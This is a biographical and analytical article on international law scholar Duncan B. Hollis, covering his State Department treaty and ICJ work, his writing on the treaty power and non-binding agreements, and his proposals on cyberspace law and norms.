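# Duncan B. Hollis: his career and work, from State Department lawyer to Temple international law scholar

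## Education and the State Department, 1992–2004

Duncan B. Hollis is an American international lawyer who holds the Laura H. Carnell chair at Temple University's law school in Philadelphia. He writes about how states make, interpret and leave treaties, and about how international law applies to cyberspace. Other international lawyers probably know him best as the editor of *The Oxford Guide to Treaties*. Before he became a professor, he worked for six years as a lawyer at the U.S. State Department, more than half of that time in the office that handles treaties. He first encountered several of the questions he later studied while working there.

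### Training and a Gulf War claim

Hollis graduated summa cum laude from Bowdoin College in Maine in 1992, with majors in government and Asian studies. In May 1996 he completed a joint program, earning a law degree from Boston College, where he won the prize for the highest academic rank, and a master's from the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University, where he studied public international law and security. His July 2026 CV, Temple University Beasley School of Law's *Duncan B. Hollis*, and an older résumé from the same school agree on every date from these years. As a student he published a law review note on Chechnya whose subtitle includes the phrase "legal and political international norms". The distinction between legal and political norms became one of his main subjects.

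From October 1996 to March 1998 he was an associate at Steptoe & Johnson, a Washington law firm. According to his CV, he helped file a claim before the United Nations Compensation Commission that led to an award of $505 million. The UN Security Council had set up the Commission to pay for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The Council had already settled that Iraq was liable, so panels of commissioners decided whether a loss had happened, whether it followed directly from the invasion, and how much it was worth.

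Hollis does not name the client, but one award matches the figure. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1999) recommended $505,587,451 for Saudi Arabian Texaco, whose oil wells and refinery Iraqi troops had wrecked. The timing also fits. Texaco asked for about $880 million in 1992 and raised its claim to $1.52 billion in 1997, while Hollis was at the firm. The revised claim replaced profits lost on unpumped oil with an estimate of the lasting damage to the value of the whole business, and added income from investments that the war had delayed. The panel allowed about a third of the revised claim. Steptoe's *Public International Law*, a page on the firm's practice, mentions Gulf War claims for numerous American energy companies but does not name Texaco, so the identification is likely but not certain. Hollis was a junior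 lawyer at the firm and left more than a year before the award.

### The Office of the Legal Adviser

In March 1998 he joined the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, whose lawyers advise the Secretary of State and the department's bureaus, draft and negotiate international agreements, and represent the United States before international tribunals. The U.S. Department of State's *Practicing Law in the Office of the Legal Adviser* (2007), a recruiting page from three years after he left, describes an office of about 175 permanent attorneys in 23 sections, with 12 to 14 hires a year from nearly 1,000 applicants. Lawyers typically change sections every two or three years, which explains why Hollis held three quite different jobs in six years.

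Until October 1999, Hollis worked in buildings and acquisitions, where he oversaw contracts, real estate and security matters for U.S. embassies. He also represented the department before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between federal agencies and their contractors, and assisted in litigation at the Court of Federal Claims. He then moved to treaty affairs, where he worked for three and a half years.

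### How the United States makes a treaty

A treaty lawyer in Washington has to keep two meanings of the word "treaty" in mind. Kirgis (1997) explains in *International Agreements and U.S. Law* that in international law, a treaty is any agreement between states, or other bodies with international legal standing, that they intend to have legal effect under international law. In U.S. law, the word covers only agreements that go to the Senate. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty in either sense, and a "convention" or "protocol" may be one in both.

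Under State Department rules known as the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 circular, officials may not open treaty negotiations, or even exploratory talks, until the Secretary of State or an authorized officer approves in writing. The office that wants the treaty submits a request, and the Legal Adviser's lawyers attach a memorandum on the legal authority for it. Approval to negotiate does not include approval to sign. Negotiators need clearance to offer a position beyond their instructions, and the Legal Adviser's office must approve the final text. These steps follow the U.S. Department of State's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), the successor to the edition in force during Hollis's time, the U.S. Department of State's *Negotiation and Signature* (1985).

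Signing a treaty ends the negotiation but does not yet bind the United States. The president next submits the text to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations can report it to the full Senate or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire when a Congress ends, so it can stay with the committee for years. If it reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification" rather than on the treaty itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a simple majority can attach reservations and other conditions to the resolution, but the resolution passes only with two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can therefore block a treaty.

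In this vote the Senate gives its advice and consent, though people often call it ratification. The president ratifies the treaty by signing an instrument of ratification and depositing it, according to the Council for a Livable World's *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate*. Even then the treaty may not be in force, since its terms set when it takes effect, often after a certain number of states have ratified it.

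The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Hollis helped to negotiate, shows how long making a treaty can take. The Council of Europe sponsored it, and the United States joined the drafting as a non-member. It requires its parties to criminalize acts such as breaking into computer systems, give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations. The United States signed in November 2001. The president sent the treaty to the Senate two years later, the Senate consented in August 2006, and the convention entered into force for the United States in January 2007. By then, Hollis had been teaching for more than two years. His CV lists him as one of the U.S. negotiators but does not specify which provisions he worked on. It lists the same role for U.S. agreements with the European Union on extradition and on legal assistance in criminal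 cases, and for a convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific.

Most of his work in the treaty office was less visible than that. He reviewed agreements that other parts of the government had negotiated, told agencies and foreign governments what existing treaties meant, and worked with the Senate committee and the White House on getting treaties approved. He also handled related constitutional questions about the separation of powers between president and Congress, federalism (how far a treaty may reach into matters the states normally control), and the Compact Clause, which forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent.

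### Agreements without the Senate, and law without agreements

The United States can also bind itself internationally without a two-thirds vote, through an executive agreement. Such an agreement is a treaty under international law and equally binding, but it has a different basis in domestic law. The president may rely on an earlier treaty that allows for further agreements, on an act of Congress, or on the president's own constitutional powers, for instance as commander in chief. Brookings (2020), a Washington think tank, notes that when Congress is involved, it has usually given its authority before negotiations start and only rarely approves a finished text.

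The State Department mostly chooses the route, and officials bring doubtful cases to the treaty office first. The 2006 rules list eight factors to weigh, none of them decisive, including how much risk the agreement carries for the nation, whether it will affect state law, what Congress prefers, what the government did with similar agreements, and how quickly it needs this one. Officials must also take "the utmost care" not to invade the powers of the Senate or Congress, and consult Congress when the question is serious. Still, the executive branch judges when it needs the Senate's permission, which is awkward if one takes the Senate's role seriously.

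A non-binding agreement is even further removed from the Senate because it creates no legal obligation. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs made promises about borders and human rights. A government that breaks such a promise may suffer politically, but it has not violated international law. Under the usual test, the parties' intention determines whether an agreement is binding, and that intention can be hard to establish when the negotiators preferred to leave it vague.

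*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) identifies agreements and customary international law as the two main sources of international law. Customary rules are unwritten. They arise when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this is not customary law, because nobody thinks the law requires it. Shielding foreign governments from most lawsuits in domestic courts is customary law, since states do it believing they are legally obliged to.

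States seldom explain why they act as they do, so lawyers have to infer what states believe from their conduct. An old puzzle is that if a practice becomes law only once states believe it is law, the first states to believe it were apparently mistaken.

### Two cases at The Hague

While in the treaty office, Hollis worked on two lawsuits against the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states. He served as counsel in one, in a speaking or advisory role, and worked on drafting in the other.

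Mexico brought the *Avena* case on January 9, 2003, on behalf of 54 Mexicans on death row in ten U.S. states (Congressional Digest, *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals*, 2004). It relied on the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell that person, without delay, of the right to have their consulate informed. Mexico argued that the police had failed to do this, so its consuls had lost the chance to help in time. The case raised a federalism problem because local police and state courts had made the arrests and imposed the sentences, but the federal government had made the treaty and had to answer for the alleged violations.

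Carter (2003), in *Compliance with ICJ Provisional Measures and the Meaning of Review and Reconsideration*, counted three such suits against the United States in five years. Paraguay and Germany brought the first two. In both cases the Court issued provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect the parties' rights until judgment, but Virginia and Arizona executed the prisoners anyway. In 2001 the Court ruled that these orders are legally binding.

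Hollis served as counsel to the United States at this interim stage. Mexico wanted an order covering all its nationals on death row, and the United States asked the International Court of Justice to issue none. According to the press release on the *Case concerning Avena and Other Mexican Nationals* (2003), the judges unanimously ordered the United States on February 5, 2003, to take "all measures necessary" to prevent the execution of three named men before the final judgment. They left out the others because those men did not face execution in the near future.

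Hollis had moved to another section by the time of the final judgment on March 31, 2004. The Court held that the United States had broken the convention in nearly all the cases and had to provide "review and reconsideration" of the convictions and sentences. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without an act of Congress, and that the president could not order Texas to comply. Mexico went back to The Hague, where the Court again ordered the United States to prevent executions on July 16, 2008 (Giorgetti 2008, *Introductory Note to International Court of Justice*), but Texas executed José Medellín three weeks later.

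*Oil Platforms* was older and concerned the use of force. In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the U.S. Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit a U.S.-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged an American frigate, and said it had attacked the platforms in self-defense. Iran sued in 1992 under the two countries' 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce, arguing that the attacks had violated the treaty's guarantee of freedom of commerce. The United States replied that the treaty allowed measures necessary to protect its essential security interests, and it brought a counterclaim over Iranian attacks on shipping.

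Hollis drafted arguments for the American side and received the department's Superior Honor Award for it. In November 2003, the Court found that the attacks did not qualify as necessary security measures, because the United States had not shown that they met the legal conditions for self-defense. But it found no breach of the commerce guarantee, because one set of platforms was out of operation when the Navy struck, and a U.S. embargo had ended direct oil trade between the two countries before the later attack. The Court therefore awarded Iran no compensation. It also rejected the American counterclaim.

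Judges Rosalyn Higgins and Thomas Buergenthal objected that the Court had no need to rule on the American defense, since there was no breach of the treaty to excuse. The objection is fair if one thinks a court should decide only what it must. The majority answered that the two states had really been arguing about the legality of using force.

### Ozone, smelters and a rising lake

Hollis's last post, from April 2003 to June 2004, was in environmental and scientific affairs. He represented the United States in meetings on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, and on the Stockholm Convention, which restricts toxic pollutants that persist in the environment. His July 2026 CV lists a second Superior Honor Award, for the ozone negotiations. The older résumé mentions neither award, but Temple Law School's current biography, *Duncan B. Hollis*, includes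 the one for *Oil Platforms*.

The older résumé gives more detail than the newer CV on his negotiations with Canada. It lists three disputes: pollution of the Great Lakes, pollution of the Columbia River from the Trail smelter, and the Devils Lake outlet. The smelter, in British Columbia, was already in the textbooks. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that the smelter's fumes had done to farms and forests in Washington State, and lawyers still cite the decision for the customary rule that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious harm in another. Sixty years later, the dispute was over waste the smelter had discharged into the river.

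The two countries' roles were reversed in the dispute over Devils Lake, in North Dakota. The lake has no natural outlet at ordinary levels and had been flooding the land around it. The state planned to drain some of the water into a river system that flows north into Manitoba, and Canada feared that the water would carry pollution and foreign species. The federal government had to defend the state's project against Canadian objections based on a 1909 treaty on shared waters. The dispute was still unresolved when Hollis left for Temple in the summer of 2004, and he published a chapter on it three years later.

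## Temple, treaties and the first work on cyberspace, 2004–2016

Hollis joined Temple's law school as an assistant professor in July 2004, becoming an associate professor in 2007 and a full professor in 2011. He held a rotating chair named for James E. Beasley from 2012 to 2017 and has held the Laura H. Carnell chair since July 2019. According to his CV, published by Temple Law School, he was also associate dean for academic affairs from January 2011 to July 2018. He oversaw the school's class schedules and curriculum in that role, and published his best-known book during those years.

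According to a Temple University biography, Hollis studies who has the authority to make, interpret and apply international law, and who may apply it to people and institutions inside a country. He mostly studies these questions through treaties. At Temple he began to challenge some of the accepted answers he had worked with at the State Department.

### What may a treaty be about?

In *Executive Federalism*, Hollis (2006) described "treaty" as having a double life, because the word has two legal meanings. International law hardly restricts the subjects on which two countries may agree. The U.S. Constitution, however, divides power between the federal government and the states, and a treaty might offer a way around that division. The question is whether, when Congress has no power to regulate some local matter, the president and the Senate could make a treaty about it and Congress could then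 pass the law to carry out the treaty.

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law on hunting migratory birds that Congress had passed to carry out a treaty. The Court held that the powers the Constitution reserves to the states do not limit what treaties may cover, and that Congress may implement a valid treaty even where it could not otherwise legislate. Warshawsky (2024), in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, counted six Supreme Court opinions that had cited the case since the turn of the century, compared with at least 1,000 law review articles.

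Some lawyers believed that a treaty still had to deal with a matter of "international concern". The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of U.S. law, included this limit in 1965 and rejected it in 1987. The issue came up again in *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which prosecutors had used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who tried to poison her husband's lover. The Court ruled that the law did not reach her conduct and did not decide the scope of the treaty power, but Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito went further and insisted that treaties must address matters of international concern.

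In *An Intersubjective Treaty Power*, Hollis (2015) sided with the three justices. He found support for some version of the test in the original meaning of the Constitution, historical practice, court decisions, the structure of the government and practical considerations. His argument does not require taking a side on *Missouri v. Holland*, because a reader can accept the test whether or not they think the states' reserved powers limit treaties.

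It is harder to say what the test would exclude. Hollis proposes an "intersubjective" test, using social scientists' word for things that exist because a group believes in them, such as the value of money. Under this test, a subject is international because governments share an understanding that it is, not because it appears on a fixed list. Critics had already dismissed the international concern test as too weak to protect the states, and the intersubjective version seems open to the same complaint. Governments now make treaties about child custody, tobacco and disability. If signing a treaty is itself good evidence that two governments share a concern, few treaties will fail the test.

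Saikrishna Prakash, a constitutional scholar, presented the strongest rival view in the same issue of the *Notre Dame Law Review*. *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution* (2015) argues that the original Constitution put no limits on the subjects of treaties. Prakash reached this view reluctantly, since he would prefer such limits on policy grounds. The text also supports his view, at least at first sight, because the treaty-making clause names no subjects.

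Others want a tighter limit on treaties than Hollis does. Law & Liberty's *Federalism and the Treaty Power* defends Justice Thomas's view that treaties must concern dealings between nations. On this view, how a country treats its own citizens is not such a dealing, even if another country cares a great deal about it. That would make the validity of human rights treaties doubtful. They would probably pass Hollis's test, since governments have treated human rights as a proper subject for treaties for decades.

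Ten years later, Hollis (2025), in *The Original Meaning of Treaties*, examined the word "treaty" itself. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, but its Compact Clause lets them make compacts with Congress's consent, so the two words presumably mean different things. For nearly two centuries, all three branches of the federal government had assumed that nobody could recover the difference. Hollis looked for it in the law of nations, as international law was then called. There, "compact" was the general word for an international agreement, and a treaty was one kind of compact: a commitment between sovereigns that they still had to carry out. If they had already carried it out, it was a "convention". Lesser authorities could also make agreements, and an agreement made without authority was a "sponsion". His evidence includes agreements made by George Washington and Benedict Arnold.

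This article is about who makes treaties and what kind of promise they contain, whereas the 2015 article was about their subjects. It bears on when a president may bypass the Senate, a question Hollis dealt with in government, because some of today's executive agreements might not have counted as treaties in the 1780s. The argument's main weakness, which Hollis admits, is that neither the dictionaries of the period nor the records of the framing explicitly apply these definitions to the Constitution's text. He has to infer from the framers' education and early American practice that they had the technical meanings in mind, and a skeptic can doubt that the people who ratified the Constitution read it that way.

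### Two reference books and a blog

Hollis's first book as an editor, *National Treaty Law and Practice* (2005, with two co-editors), describes how nineteen countries handle treaties in their own legal systems. In Britain a treaty has no force in court until Parliament legislates, while Dutch courts can apply many treaties directly. Justice Stephen Breyer cited the book in his dissent in *Medellín v. Texas*, in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce the *Avena* judgment. He reasoned that because national rules differ so widely, a treaty among many countries will seldom specify its effect in each one's courts, so the lack of such language proves little.

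*The Oxford Guide to Treaties* (2012; second edition 2020) is a handbook for people who draft treaties and argue about them. It covers how treaties are formed, applied and interpreted, and how states can leave them. Hollis edited it and wrote the chapter on what counts as a treaty, while other specialists wrote most of the rest. The last part groups clauses from real treaties by the problem they address, such as entry into force, reservations, federal states or withdrawal, so that negotiators can compare wordings. In 2013 the American Society of International Law gave the book a certificate of merit for "high technical craftsmanship and utility to practicing lawyers".

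He also wrote for *Opinio Juris*, a blog where academics and practitioners discuss international law. His CV lists him as a regular contributor from 2006 to 2018 and an emeritus contributor since. Temple University's biography also describes him as a regular contributor, and a colleague writing at The Volokh Conspiracy, another law blog, calls him a co-blogger. Some other biographies mention a place on the board of *Opinio Juris*. He used the blog partly to announce his research. In a 2015 post, *An Intersubjective Treaty Power*, he joked that his article on both treaties and foreign relations might annoy a reader who had asked for more posts on treaties and fewer on foreign relations. He also used the blog to answer critics, most extensively about his first big proposal for cyberspace.

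### Neither crime nor war

Hollis came to cyberspace law more or less by accident. In a keynote speech printed in *Fall Cyberwar Symposium* (2012), he recalled that the State Department sent him in 2001 to help negotiate the final clauses of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, although he worked on neither computers nor crime. By 2012 he did not consider the convention a great success. Russia had refused to join, and police cooperation under it usually took months, while a cybercrime takes a fraction of a second.

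Hollis expected the debate about cyberattacks to follow the one about terrorism, with some people calling the attacks crimes, some calling them acts of war, and some calling them both. When floods of junk traffic knocked Estonia's networks offline in 2007, its government spoke of an act of war and also opened criminal investigations. Hollis accepted that criminal law and the law of war both apply to cyberattacks, but thought that they work badly there.

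The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, but lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack amounts to force. Hollis gave the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. He had heard distinguished lawyers argue both ways at about half a dozen conferences on cyber issues in a year. The *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyberwar, compares an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force and lists several factors to consider. Hollis thought a court could apply such a list but doubted that an officer under attack could.

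He thought a deeper problem was that criminal law and the law of war both depend on attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack. On the internet, skilled attackers can hide or leave a false trail to someone else. In 1998, senior Pentagon officials told the White House that Iraq had to be behind a series of intrusions into military computers, but the culprits were three teenagers. Investigators traced the July 2009 attacks on American and South Korean websites to Brighton, England, but nobody concluded that Britain was responsible. A mistake could also start a war. If the United States responds to an attack with force against a country that had nothing to do with it, or that considers it a police matter, that country may regard the American response as the first illegal use of force.

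Hollis probably overstated the case when he wrote that law cannot regulate the people behind cyberthreats. In 2014, U.S. prosecutors indicted five members of the Chinese army by name for hacking American companies, although an indictment is not an arrest. By 2016, Hollis was writing that attribution is possible and "takes time and skill".

### A distress call for computers

Hollis saw little hope in regulating the technology or the victims if the law could not reach attackers. Redesigning the internet to identify every user would be expensive and would end the anonymity that protects dissidents. Nobody knows how to verify a ban on cyberweapons. Proposals to force companies to secure their networks better, or to let the government monitor them, had met strong political resistance.

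In April 2010 he and David Post, a fellow law professor, wrote a newspaper op-ed suggesting instead an SOS for cyberspace, like the one used at sea. *An SOS for Cyberspace?* (Opinio Juris, 2010) explains that anyone who hears an SOS at sea and can help must do so, whether the cause is a hurricane, pirates or a broken engine, and nobody has to establish who or what is to blame. In 2007, for example, an American destroyer helped a North Korean ship that Somali pirates had attacked, although the two countries are bitter enemies.

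In *An e-SOS for Cyberspace*, Hollis (2011) proposed a new duty under international law to assist victims of the most severe cyberthreats. States would have to agree on which threats count as severe. They could list protected targets, such as hospitals, dams and nuclear plants, or consider how immediate the harm is, how far it spreads, and what effects it has outside the computers. An attack that shuts down the power grid would qualify because people would probably die.

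States would also have to decide who must help. Hollis suggested starting with those technically close to the problem. If attack traffic crosses an internet provider's network, the provider would have to help stop it. If a victim traces the traffic to another country, that country would have to act, even if the traffic had started elsewhere. In 2007, Estonia asked Russia to cut off traffic that seemed to come from there. Russia answered that someone was probably using its systems and did nothing, but a duty to assist would have required it to help even if that was true.

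Hollis hoped that the duty would also deter attacks, because a government that secretly launched one might have to help repair the damage. This seems optimistic, since such a government would have good reason to help slowly and badly, and the victim might not want to give it access to the affected systems.

The objections began before the article was published. Opinio Juris' *An e-SOS for Cyberspace* (2010) records that Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, doubted that ideas from the physical world would apply to cyberspace, because a sinking ship is easier to recognize than a severe computer crime. Hollis replied that the law of the sea never precisely defined "distress" either, and that negotiators had deliberately left the word vague.

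Jensen (2011), in *Eric Jensen responds to Duncan Hollis*, made the most detailed criticisms. A nearby ship must help, and can help, because it is nearby. Online, the person best able to help may be on the other side of the world. Using technical closeness instead does not fully solve this, because victims often cannot tell during an attack what is wrong or where it comes from. This is a good point, since it brings back part of the attribution problem. Jensen also thought the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) could become the first line of defense for much of the world, because companies are under attack all the time while ships rarely need rescuing. Skilled helpers would also not want to reveal their methods to victims, who would naturally want to watch them work.

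In *Duncan B. Hollis Responds to Professors Eric Jensen and Jonathan Zittrain*, Hollis (2011) pointed out that the U.S. Coast Guard alone received 31,562 distress calls in 2003. This shows that calls are not rare, but rescue is the Coast Guard's job, and Jensen worried that the NSA would end up doing that job for everyone. Hollis's better answer was to build the duty in tiers, with a first group of responders who could call on others only if they needed to. On secrecy, he noted that victims could choose not to call, and that states could agree in advance on what help to give, as they already do for nuclear accidents.

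Jonathan Zittrain, an internet law scholar at Harvard, worried that attacks might come too fast for people to decide whether to send an SOS or answer one. He also worried that states might start to label minor incidents as emergencies and make them worse. In *Jonathan Zittrain responds to Duncan Hollis* (2011), he preferred help that didn't require an SOS. Websites could store copies of the pages they link to, so that if one site went down, visitors could get its contents from another. Hollis liked the idea but said it dealt with only one kind of attack, and he doubted that informal cooperation could bind hostile governments.

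The proposal got some attention from governments. Temple Law School, which was praising its own professor, reports that Estonia's foreign minister called for an e-SOS system and that a group of government experts at the United Nations included a version of the duty in the norms it recommended in 2015. The experts' norm is voluntary, whereas Hollis had wanted a legal duty. He and Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment also proposed a kind of Red Cross for cyberspace, a neutral body for victims who don't trust governments with access to their systems.

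### How a norm spreads

By then, governments that doubted a cyber treaty would work were calling for voluntary norms instead. Hollis and Martha Finnemore, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied how such norms work, in research partly funded by the U.S. government. They complained that diplomats spent their time on what norms should contain, as if announcing a norm made people follow it.

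*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis 2016) uses a standard definition of a norm, a shared expectation about the proper behavior of actors with a given identity, and divides it into four parts. *Identity* is the group the norm covers, such as all states, two states or all software developers. *Behavior* is what the norm requires of that group. *Propriety* is the basis for judging the behavior right or wrong. Law can provide that basis, but so can a political deal, professional training or culture. *Collective expectations* are the group's shared beliefs about the other three parts.

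Some norms arise from habit. People at a week-long meeting sit down at random on Monday, and by Friday everyone knows whose seat is whose. But most of the norms that governments care about need promoters, who describe a problem in a way that makes their solution look natural and often find an organization to carry it. Promoters can use incentives (including threats), persuasion, or socialization, which relies on others' wish to belong to a group or keep its respect. If enough members adopt a norm, the rest may follow quickly. These tools can undermine each other. When an Israeli day care center fined parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late because they saw the fine as a price.

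The American campaign against commercial cyberespionage is a good test. The United States wanted governments to stop hacking foreign companies to benefit their own, while leaving ordinary spying alone. It feared that the practice would become normal if China continued and nobody objected, and it brought the 2014 indictments partly to prevent that. American officials used all three tools at once. They argued that the theft damaged economies and national security, threatened sanctions, and publicly shamed China. China rejected the charges and pointed to leaked evidence that the NSA had hacked the Chinese company Huawei, but it accepted the norm in September 2015. Britain made a similar deal with China the next month, and the G20 endorsed the norm in November.

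On paper, all four parts were in place within three months. The identity grew from two states to the G20, the behavior was fairly specific, and the propriety rested on political commitments. The shared expectation was doubtful, and experts were already arguing in early 2016 about whether China had cut back. Finnemore and Hollis warn against dismissing even an insincere promise, because activists later used the Soviet Union's insincere human rights promises at Helsinki to press for change. So far, the warning has not held up well in this case. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign against companies, and American and British officials accused China of breaking its word.

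Skeptics would have expected this. *Geopolitics Keeps Overruling Cyber Norms, So What's the Alternative?* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, grants that negotiating norms helps governments understand each other, but argues that norms have a limited effect on behavior when they conflict with a country's core interests. Nye's *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (2017) is more sympathetic to norms, but supplies some of the best evidence for the skeptics. In July 2015 the UN experts, including Russia's, recommended that states not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, an attack that many attributed to Russia hit Ukraine's power system, and hardly anyone pointed out that it might violate the new norm. Russia could have replied that it was not at peace with Ukraine. The United States then accused Russia of interfering in its 2016 election. Nye concluded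 that only narrow elites had internalized the norms.

Finnemore and Hollis's account is consistent with all of this, because they say failure may even be the most common outcome and decline to predict which norms will succeed. But that also makes the account hard to disprove. Under it, a norm has spread if states obey it, and states that only pretend to obey may later accept it sincerely. Nye makes a related criticism of the broader theory that norms pass through a life cycle. He argues that nobody can say how long each stage should take or whether a norm will reach the next one.

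## Advisory roles and public commentary, 2017–2026

In January 2017 Hollis joined the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States (OAS) on legal matters. All 35 independent states of the Americas belong to the OAS, and they elect the Committee's eleven jurists. The members study legal questions and draft texts, and they may propose ways to develop or codify international law. They do not decide disputes, and no government has to follow their advice. Hollis served until December 2020 and was rapporteur for two projects, one on treaties and one on cyberspace.

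### Guidelines for agreements that may not bind

The treaty project began in October 2016, three months before Hollis joined the Committee, when its members met legal advisers from the region's foreign ministries. Brazil's representative asked the Committee to study how states use memoranda of understanding, a title that governments give to both binding and non-binding texts. Chile and Peru wanted the study to include agreements made by ministries, agencies, provinces and cities. Hollis (2020) explains in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* that governments made these requests because such agreements were multiplying and it was often unclear to them which ones were law. Two governments could disagree about whether a text they had both signed was a treaty. Governments were also often unsure who had the power to make these agreements and what legal effects they had.

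Hollis sent all OAS members a questionnaire in September 2017. Ten states, including Brazil, Mexico and the United States, had replied by the following February. Canada, Panama and Paraguay replied later, bringing the total to 13, a little over a third of the membership. The project took seven reports, and the Committee adopted the resulting 29 guidelines, with commentaries, in August 2020.

The Guidelines define an agreement as a commitment about future behavior to which the participants consent. Friends who plan a trip together have made such an agreement, though no court would enforce it. International law governs a treaty, national law usually governs a contract, and no law governs a political commitment, Hollis's term for a non-binding agreement. The definition excludes statements by one government alone and joint statements of opinion that contain no commitment.

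The usual test of whether an agreement is binding is what the parties intended, but some governments and courts apply an objective test, which relies on the wording and the circumstances regardless of what the signatories had in mind. The two tests can produce different results. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's foreign minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude a treaty.

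Hollis first offered to draft general principles that would have committed OAS members to the intent test, but he advised the Committee against doing so because the replies to his questionnaire diverged too much. Under the final Guidelines, officials should judge each text individually, remember that the other side may use a different test, and state during negotiations or in the text whether they mean it to be binding.

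A table lists wording typical of each kind of agreement. "Shall" points to a treaty, as do clauses on how states may join or leave. But Hollis warns that no particular word settles whether an agreement is a treaty. Negotiators can soften even "shall" by writing "shall work towards".

Hollis made mostly small corrections in response to states' comments on the last draft, and he turned some requests down. Colombia wanted to define a treaty as an agreement that generates binding obligations. Hollis answered that some treaties do other things, such as creating an organization or permitting conduct without requiring it. He also kept the references to controversial court cases involving OAS members, including one between Argentina and Uruguay, because he thought officials should know about decisions they dislike.

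In the Guidelines, an "inter-institutional agreement" is one between government institutions of different states, such as two environment ministries or two border provinces. States disagree about whether such an agreement can be a treaty. Colombia does not recognize agreements by its own ministries or regions as binding under international law, while other states allow binding ones. Hollis left the question to each state, but recommended that any state that lets its institutions make binding agreements set up a procedure for authorizing them and tell other governments about it. He also advised the parties to settle who is legally responsible if something goes wrong. Both states can accept responsibility, or the agreement can limit it to the ministries or provinces that signed. For political commitments, which are often made without any central control, he suggested an approval procedure and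 a national registry.

Sabrina Schäfer and Florian Held, who had experience in the German foreign ministry's treaty division, criticized the Guidelines in Völkerrechtsblog's *Memoranda of (Mis)Understandings (Part II)* (2021). They thought it impractical to use the word "agreement" for both binding and non-binding texts, since many governments avoid it in non-binding texts because it suggests a treaty. They also pointed out that the Guidelines are voluntary, so a government negotiating with an OAS member cannot assume that its partner will follow them.

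Their larger objection was that a lack of common standards may not be the main problem. The lists of binding and non-binding wording they had seen, including Hollis's, were already very similar. In their experience, officials failed to apply existing standards, so they considered the Guidelines' last section, on training, especially important. This is a fair point, though similar word lists do not help much when two courts apply different tests to the same words.

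The dispute over the word "agreement" has since reached the United Nations. Mathias Forteau, a French lawyer, is leading a study of non-binding agreements for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, counted 19 delegations, including the United States and Colombia, that opposed using the word for such texts, and 15 that accepted it or did not oppose it. He still thought the word was justified, partly because, as Hollis had also argued, the drafters of the main treaty on treaties understood that every treaty is an agreement but not every agreement is a treaty.

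Forteau also draws on Hollis's questionnaire, citing the replies of seven states in the Americas as evidence that governments understand a non-binding agreement as one that creates no international obligations. The Commission has so far been as cautious as the OAS, and Forteau writes in his draft that its conclusions are not meant to be prescriptive. In June 2026 the Commission's drafting committee presented five provisionally adopted conclusions, according to Fife (2026).

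### Asking states about cyberspace

For his other project, Hollis asked OAS members how they think international law applies to their own cyber operations. His CV, published by Temple Law School, lists five reports between August 2018 and July 2020, all with "improving transparency" in the title. Transparency matters because states usually hide both their cyber operations and their legal views on them, so outsiders have little from which to infer customary law.

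Most members did not answer, and their silence is hard to interpret. Silence can count as acceptance in international law if a state knew of a claim, was able to respond, and would have been expected to object. But a government may also stay silent because it has no lawyers working on the subject, wants to keep its options open, or would rather not draw attention to its own hacking. Ignoring a voluntary questionnaire seems particularly weak evidence of acceptance, since the questionnaire contains no claim that a state would need to reject. Hollis returned to the problem in a 2025 book chapter on state silence, written with Barrie Sander.

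From 2017 to 2024 he was also a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Some biographies still list the post as current. His main publication there was *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (2020), a paper with three co-authors about the competing efforts to set norms for cyberspace. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two parallel groups. The United States backed a small group of government experts, and Russia proposed a group open to every member state. Companies and mixed groups of governments, firms and activists were also drafting their own norms.

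Several forums can be better than one if a proposal blocked in one survives in another. But they also let a government choose the forum most likely to give it what it wants, and a small foreign ministry may not have enough staff to attend them all. In 2021 Hollis and Evan Burke published an article with the fairly hopeful title "Specialization from Fragmentation".

Hollis convenes the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace with Dapo Akande of Oxford and Harold Koh of Yale. At each workshop, international lawyers discuss one kind of target or operation. The organizers then draft a short statement of what they believe the law already requires, without waiting for governments to agree, and other international lawyers can sign it. Between May 2020 and October 2021, the organizers published five statements, on health care, vaccine research, elections, information operations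 and ransomware.

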